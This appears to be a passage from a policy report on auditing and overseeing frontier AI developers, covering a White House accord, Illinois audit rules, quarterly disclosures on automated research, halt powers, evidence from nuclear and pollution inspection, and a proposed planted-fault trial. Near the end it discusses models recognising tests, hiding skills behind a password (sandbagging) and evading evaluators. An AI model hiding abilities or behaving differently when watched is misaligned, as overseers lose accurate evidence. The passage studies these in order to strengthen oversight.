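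- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent board committee that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

This is structured much like an ordinary corporate audit. The last commitment is particularly useful because it gives outside reviewers a way to reach the board, which METR does not seem to have had in its first assessment at Anthropic.

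The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

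Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December also has only 31 days until the board committee's target date, and even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so the first board review would have to rely mostly on management's own account. The auditor may also have no standard to audit against in January, because the minimum standards aren't due until the end of that month.

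The published commitments also leave out how deep the audit should go, which internal models the auditor may see, who will read the report, and what happens if the company ignores it. A company could meet the deadline either by hiring an evaluator with access to its training runs or by hiring an accountant to check its paperwork.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Until then, its main advantage is speed, since the companies should have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

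Signing the accord is unlikely to excuse anyone from the Illinois requirement. The state will let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The accord is a voluntary pledge, so it requires neither. A later federal law could qualify, so companies that dislike having several sets of state rules have a reason to support one.

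### Quarterly disclosures on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a federal system that treats automated AI research as a special case. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives three reasons: automated research can bring on every other danger sooner, people oversee less of the work as automation grows, and most of the evidence is in internal systems that companies have reasons to keep private.

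The proposal is modeled on the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter, a developer would send the government confidential figures on how far it had automated its research. If automation changed materially between these reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change.

ARI wants the filings to rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. This distinction is sensible given the difficulties METR had with staff surveys at Anthropic. A company's computing records show how many chips its agents used, while researchers can only guess how long a task would have taken them without AI.

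The filings would also show how much of the AI's work people check. For example, if agents produce 10,000 pieces of work one quarter and 40,000 the next, and staff examine 1,000 each quarter, the share examined falls from 10% to 2.5%. The regulator could see this drop even if no model had crossed a threshold and no incident had occurred.

A high rate of checking would not be enough. ARI would also ask whether people can intervene before others use the AI's output, have the time and information to assess each action properly, and really control the decisions. These conditions overlap with comprehension audits, but ARI's regulator would collect evidence about the whole research process instead of questioning the people behind particular projects.

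In addition to disclosure, the plan would have the government set minimum standards for every company's safety framework and examine whether the company met them. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its framework ("compliance assurance") and judging whether the framework is good enough ("adequacy assurance"). The Illinois audit does not separate the two. Private verifiers could eventually help with compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself, so a company could no longer pass by setting its own thresholds too high.

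The proposal would rely mainly on scheduled examinations, but an incident report, a whistleblower or a worrying filing could also prompt one "for cause". It explicitly covers internal deployment, which avoids the gap in the state definitions of "deploy". Developers would pay private verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company.

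The main difficulty is the government's capacity. It would have to examine every covered developer from the beginning, in five areas of risk, while competing with AI companies for the same few experts. ARI therefore asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. If Congress imposed the duties without the funding, the government might have nobody qualified to read the quarterly reports.

### Who could order a halt

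In an emergency, ARI's plan would let senior officials order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, and Politico published a version of it on 16 October 2026. Under that version, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to revise that wording.

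Requiring the government to go to court first protects a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order. This is a real concern, since ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". But an agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. A short order that expires automatically seems the better compromise, because a mistaken one would last only three days, whereas the harm from a delay in stopping a model that is copying itself may be irreversible.

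ARI would also have each company write the conditions for stopping into its framework. If a company and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. The burden of delay would fall on the company, which has the best evidence and so the best chance of settling the matter quickly. The rule would also give examiners considerable power, so the law would need to provide a fast way to appeal unreasonable objections.

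### Duties for companies or for models

Most of these rules start with a model and then add a test of the company's size. Some lawyers and policy researchers would instead attach duties to the company as a whole, which they call entity-based regulation. A company that spent enough on AI development would have to meet standards for everything it did, whichever model it used.

Regulating AI companies rather than individual models suits risks that don't come from any single model. A company may run dozens of checkpoints and specialised agents, and its monitoring, security and research methods affect all of them. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an update had created a new model, and a company couldn't avoid a duty by never releasing a model. Companies can also usually tell from their budgets whether a law will cover them next year.

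How fully a rule covers a developer can depend on whether it measures revenue or spending. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion, spends $400 million a year on training and earns $50 million. If its model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the state laws treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report incidents and publish basic information, but it doesn't need a safety framework or an audit. ARI's proposal would cover it fully, because its financial test is whether a company has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better guide than revenue, since a company can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

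Company-based rules have the opposite weakness from model-based ones. They can burden a rich company whose models are harmless, and they miss a small company with a dangerous specialised model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

Rules based on a company's spending and rules based on its models' capabilities work better together. Spending could determine which companies must keep records, protect whistleblowers and accept examiners, and capabilities could determine how often the examiners come and what they test. A separate capability threshold could extend the rules to a small company whose model was dangerous. Somebody would first have to test small companies' models, perhaps with the simpler screening that Microsoft uses before its deeper assessments.

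### Undefined terms and the case for fixed dates

Many of the duties depend on words without precise definitions. A transparency report is due when a developer "substantially" modifies a model. Internal decisions matter when use is "extensive", an Illinois auditor looks for "substantial" compliance, and ARI's extra filings follow a "material" change in automation. Two careful companies could interpret these terms differently, and a careless one could choose an interpretation that delays its next report.

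ARI would write broad categories into the statute and let a regulator define the measures, so that the measures could change without a new act of Congress. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has suggested a standards body for AI, which could take on some of this technical work. It would need to be independent of the companies that supplied most of its experts, or those companies could define the terms to suit themselves.

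Fixed dates avoid most disputes about whether a review was due. If a company has to file a report by 1 April and hasn't, an attorney general can prove the violation by showing that the deadline has passed. Proving that a company failed to carry out a review triggered by a model's capabilities might require the model, the test results, several experts and a judge who could follow their testimony. With a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, many prosecutors would decide that the case wasn't worth bringing.

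Anyone can ask on 1 January 2027 whether six companies have hired auditors, but outsiders can question a company about an unreported dangerous internal model only if they know the model exists.

A company can meet every deadline with documents that are already out of date, so a law also needs events that trigger a review between deadlines. Legislators could choose events that companies already record, such as when more than 100 employees first get access to a model, or when an agent first gets permission to change training code. These events are imperfect signs of danger, but an inspector could check them in an afternoon.

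California could start with its review of definitions, due on 1 January 2027. That review currently has to cover only the terms that decide which models and developers count as frontier. Companies will keep defining "substantially modified" and "extensively internally" themselves unless the legislature adds those terms to the review.

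## Evidence on whether review works

From 2028, Illinois will be able to count how many large developers have had their yearly audit, but that count won't show whether the audits have made AI research safer. An auditor can finish on time after examining the wrong model, missing the main fault, or reporting it and getting no response.

### Six measures of success

The table shows six better measures, with invented results for one company over one year.

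| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Timely coverage | Important changes reviewed before they take effect, as a share of all important changes | 12 of 40, or 30% |
| Time to detection | Days from the change that caused a problem to its discovery | Median of 50 days |
| Missed problems | Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers don't find | 6 of 20, or 30% |
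| False alarms | Share of reported problems that a second team can't confirm | 5 of 25, or 20% |
| Lasting fixes | Share of repairs that still pass when reviewers repeat the test later | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Cost | Money and staff time for each confirmed problem | $600,000 for 20 problems, or $30,000 each |

This company would have completed one audit, and it would still have completed one audit if every result in the table were terrible.

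Timely coverage requires a full list of changes, which outsiders rarely have, though they can list public releases. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch day. The companies may have tested other models privately, so the share tested before launch could be much higher. The count also leaves out models the companies never released.

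Time to detection can mislead too, because it covers only the problems that somebody found. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company took about seven months to discover it. A company that had the same break-ins but never searched its records would have no delay to report.

Missed problems are the hardest to measure, since nobody has a list of them. One solution is to plant faults. Another is to have two teams examine the same systems separately, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If the first team finds 20 real faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the faults the first team found. It therefore probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number would be higher if some faults were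 difficult for both teams to find.

Reviewers can do better on one measure but worse on another, for example by reporting every slight suspicion, so a regulator should look at all six together.

### How companies respond to outside findings

No published study of AI review reports all six measures. The broadest evidence covers what companies do after an outsider finds a problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) draws on 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

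The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. They looked for company responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be specific, proportionate and public, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to explicitly link it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

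This is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted. It is much weaker evidence that companies don't act, because the 154 findings would include any fault a company fixed without crediting the evaluator. Nobody outside the companies knows even roughly how many were fixed this way, but if it was half, 77 significant findings (43% of the total) would still have had no adequate response.

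The sample could also make companies look worse than they are. Evaluators often show developers their results before publication and may leave out problems the developers have already fixed. However, the study did not test whether the 25 documented responses worked.

The results are probably weak evidence about embedded assessments, since most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. For evaluators without that access, requiring companies to answer each serious finding in writing would be a simple improvement. It would also show how much of the 86% is due to companies staying silent and how much to companies failing to act.

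Companies also influence which findings exist. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and developers had helped fund some of those outsiders.

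### Scores for safety frameworks

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what twelve companies promise in their published safety frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

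A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. The potential gain was largest in governance, where the combined best answers would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the combined best answers would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

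These scores measure published documents, so a company could raise its score in a week by writing better promises and would get no credit for good unpublished procedures. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), so others can challenge individual scores.

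Nobody has shown that a higher score leads to fewer incidents or faster repairs. Anthropic ranked first and still had its four break-ins in 2026, but it went looking for such incidents and published what it found. A less careful company might have had more and disclosed none, so the break-ins don't prove that the scores are useless. A better test would be whether companies with high scores respond to more of the findings in the Belfer Center's collection.

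The scores are more useful for tracking changes in a company's promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on another outside review, which concluded that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

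### Nuclear inspection that follows performance

Other industries have tested ways of organising inspections for much longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to grade each nuclear plant every 12 to 24 months on operations, maintenance, engineering and support. It also held reviews every six months and kept a watch list of troubled plants. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, recalls that the long interval between grades was a weakness, because the NRC might base a bad grade on events from nearly two years earlier and the owner could reply that the plant had improved since then.

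On 2 April 2000, the NRC replaced those grades at every operating plant. As NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000) explains, all plants now get a minimum programme of inspections, some of them by inspectors who work at the site full-time. Every quarter, each plant's owner also reports figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and how often emergency equipment was unavailable. The NRC rates each figure and each inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. Plants with more numerous and serious problems get more inspection, and the NRC can ultimately order a plant to shut down.

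This resembles a minimum schedule of reviews with triggers for deeper ones, but the nuclear triggers respond to poor performance. An AI developer would face a deeper review because its model had become more capable, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the first five full years of the NRC's oversight program. Inspectors made more than 4,000 findings, about 97% of which were green, the least serious grade. Of the 98 more serious findings, 86 were white and 12 were yellow or red. The NRC put 79 of the 103 plants under extra oversight at some point, but only five at the highest level that still allowed them to operate. It therefore gave some plants much more attention than others.

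The effect on plant safety is harder to establish. The new system started everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and the NRC reported that safety had already improved markedly since the late 1980s. The NRC had tried the system at 13 reactors in 1999, but mainly to find out which procedures needed changing.

The most worrying result came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in March 2002 that corrosion had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. All the plant's ratings were green that quarter, so by the NRC's measures it was among the best in the Midwest. According to Lochbaum, the NRC later calculated that Davis-Besse had come closer to a meltdown than any US reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The extra inspections depended on warning signs, and the ratings had shown none. Four years after the discovery, GAO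 still considered the system too weak at recognising early signs of decline.

Critics also thought that repairs took too long. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, calculated that nearly 20% of reactors had spent at least 40% of the system's first ten years under extra oversight, and took this as a sign that the NRC was not getting problems fixed. The figure could also mean that inspectors continued the extra oversight until owners had made proper repairs. Lochbaum, who wrote for the same group, judged the new system imperfect but better than the old one.

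A safety rating can improve even if the underlying problem hasn't been fixed. Power Magazine reported that when the nuclear industry asked the NRC to close white findings sooner, NRC staff warned that an indicator might return to green even if the plant's owner had taken no corrective action. An AI company's monitoring figures could also recover without a fix, for example because its agents had moved to different work, so better figures cannot replace a retest.

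### Auditor pay in Gujarat

Much stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. The law required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and filed a yearly report.

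The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor, and some audits cost less than measuring the pollution would have. The researchers took this as a sign that auditors had not taken some of the readings.

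The trial covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

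Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced the share of false readings by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one because its incentives were different.

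The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. This is unusually good evidence, because few studies of auditing measure whether audits reduce the harm they are supposed to prevent.

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. A regulator that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller benefit, because auditors would have less reason to fear a second measurement.

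### More inspections or better targets

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested more frequent inspections in a second Indian trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose.

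The researchers used the trial's results to model how the regulator and the plants behave. In the model's simulations, the visits that inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the researchers directly observed the small effect of doubling inspections.

This is the best available evidence for directing reviews to where the risk is greatest instead of visiting everyone more often. The inspectors had poor information about which plants were polluting, but their choices still helped. An imperfect measure of AI capability might therefore be good enough to decide where to send reviewers next. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

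Random visits are still useful despite this result. A company that knows what attracts inspectors can learn to avoid it, and only visits that don't depend on warning signs can reveal a plant like Davis-Besse. A review team that spent some of its time on randomly chosen systems would also learn how often its own judgement was wrong.

### Consequences that increase with repeated faults

Inspections work partly because of what happens afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some air polluters "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of this escalation.

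An earlier version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes an oil refinery in Texas that received the label in 2011 after someone closed the wrong valve and caused a leak. The fine for a smaller release in 2012 was twice what it would otherwise have been. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after investing in pollution controls, including better monitoring.

The researchers had seven years of data on nearly all US facilities in highly polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. They estimated how costly plants found fines, inspections and new equipment, and then simulated a system without escalation. In the published results, pollution damage rose by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage constant, fines would have had to rise by 519%, to about six times their former level.

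Nobody has tried abolishing escalation, so these figures are predictions. They depend on plants weighing future penalties roughly as the model assumes. But the reasoning is plausible, since a plant that has just made its first mistake gets a chance to fix it, and the threat of much worse treatment gives it a reason to. The 2018 version also found that making fines escalate even faster would have had little long-term effect.

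This evidence supports treating AI companies more strictly when a serious finding stays unresolved or a repaired fault returns. It is less relevant to whether reviews should increase with a model's capability, because capability is not an offence.

The consequences for AI companies would also have to be different. Blundell and colleagues estimated that being a high priority violator burdened a plant, on average, as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter. That amount would be too small to matter to a frontier developer. A two-week delay to a training run, or a limit on what its AI agents may do, would give it a much stronger reason to repair the fault.

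### What carries over to AI

The evidence on auditors' incentives probably applies best to AI, since it concerns how people behave more than the plants they inspect. Nonprofits such as METR, which take no payment for this work, have little in common with Gujarat's cheapest auditors. But the Illinois law and the White House accord will create a market in which companies hire their own auditors, and some of those auditors will want to be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. The proposal resembles Gujarat's central fund, and the trial's results support adding random assignment and unannounced second checks.

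Those second checks were simple in Gujarat because a technician could measure the same pollutant at the same place. Capability is much harder to measure. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't show the upper limit of what it can do. If a second team gets a higher score, the first team underestimated the model. If both get the same low score, they may have made the same mistake, or the model may have recognised both tests and behaved differently.

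One response is to check what models do in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that reviewers need to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Reviewers can use sampling to estimate how much the tests missed, but it can't replace a review before a change.

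Second checks on AI could be fairer to the first reviewer than those in Gujarat, where a factory's pollution might change between visits. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, along with its tools and settings, and a second team can examine the same copy months later.

But the saved copy won't represent the company's current model for long. The Gujarat researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audit, when most plants would still have had much the same equipment. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI models can finish tasks about 2.6 times as long after six months. A seven-year study like the one on US air pollution would describe companies and models that no longer existed.

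There are also far fewer AI companies than factories. Researchers wouldn't learn much from randomly assigning six companies to two kinds of review, because one unusual company would dominate the result. They would need to randomise something that each company has in large numbers, such as changes to its systems. They also can't judge reviews by how many catastrophes they prevent, because catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to count.

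### A feasible trial

Researchers running a trial could instead plant known faults and randomly assign when reviews happen. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes testing a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this because pollution varies naturally and they could measure it.

The six companies that signed the White House accord would be natural participants in a trial. Each would list its important changes, such as a new internal model, a new agent permission or a monitoring update, as they happened. A lottery would give half the changes an extra review within a week. The others would wait for the next quarterly review, which would cover both groups. The trial would only add reviews, so the companies would still carry out every urgent review their own rules required.

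A small independent team would add a harmless fault to about one change in four. It could mislabel an agent's activity, leave an unnecessary permission on an isolated account, or report test results from an older checkpoint. A second monitor would cover any gap this created. The team would give a sealed list of the faults to someone on the board's safety committee, who could have any of them removed immediately. Neither the reviewers nor the engineers under review would know which changes contained a fault.

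The trial would need more faults to detect a smaller difference between the groups. If quarterly reviews alone find 50% of the faults and the extra reviews raise this to 80%, about 40 faults in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six companies could supply enough in a year by hosting 14 faults each, or 84 in total. With one fault for every four changes, each company would contribute 56 changes, or about one a week. If the extra reviews raised the rate only from 65% to 80%, the trial would need about 140 faults in each group. It would need still more if faults at the same company tended to be found or missed together.

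Extra quick reviews will almost always find some faults sooner, because they happen sooner. It would be more useful to know how many additional faults they find by the end of the quarter, how many false alarms they raise and how much staff time they take. If they find hardly anything that the quarterly review would have missed, a company might do better to reserve them for changes that could cause serious harm within weeks.

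A second team would repeat a random fifth of the reviews, using saved copies of the models and logs. It would try to confirm the problems already reported and look for any the first team had missed. Three months after each repair, reviewers would repeat the original test on whatever model the company was then using. These checks, together with the planted faults and the list of changes, would provide results for all six measures.

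The trial could test capability evaluations separately. A developer can train a copy of a model to hide a skill unless the user enters a password, then ask evaluators who don't have the password to estimate the model's ability. Since the developer knows the true ability, it can calculate how often the evaluators underestimate it. Models that learn to hide a skill on their own may do so in ways that are harder to detect, so a good result would not prove that evaluators can catch them.

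Planted faults have a similar limitation. The team can plant only problems it has thought of, and reviewers may look more carefully when they know some faults are deliberate, so the detection rate would probably be higher than for real faults. The estimate from two independent teams' lists would help, because it uses the real problems they find.

Companies may fear that a poor result will embarrass them or attract prosecutors' attention. The researchers could publish combined results for all six companies and give each company its own figures privately, as long as reviewers remained free to report any real danger they found. They should also publish the measures and the planned analysis before the trial begins, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure afterwards. Each new trial would need new faults, because models might have learned about the old ones from their training data.
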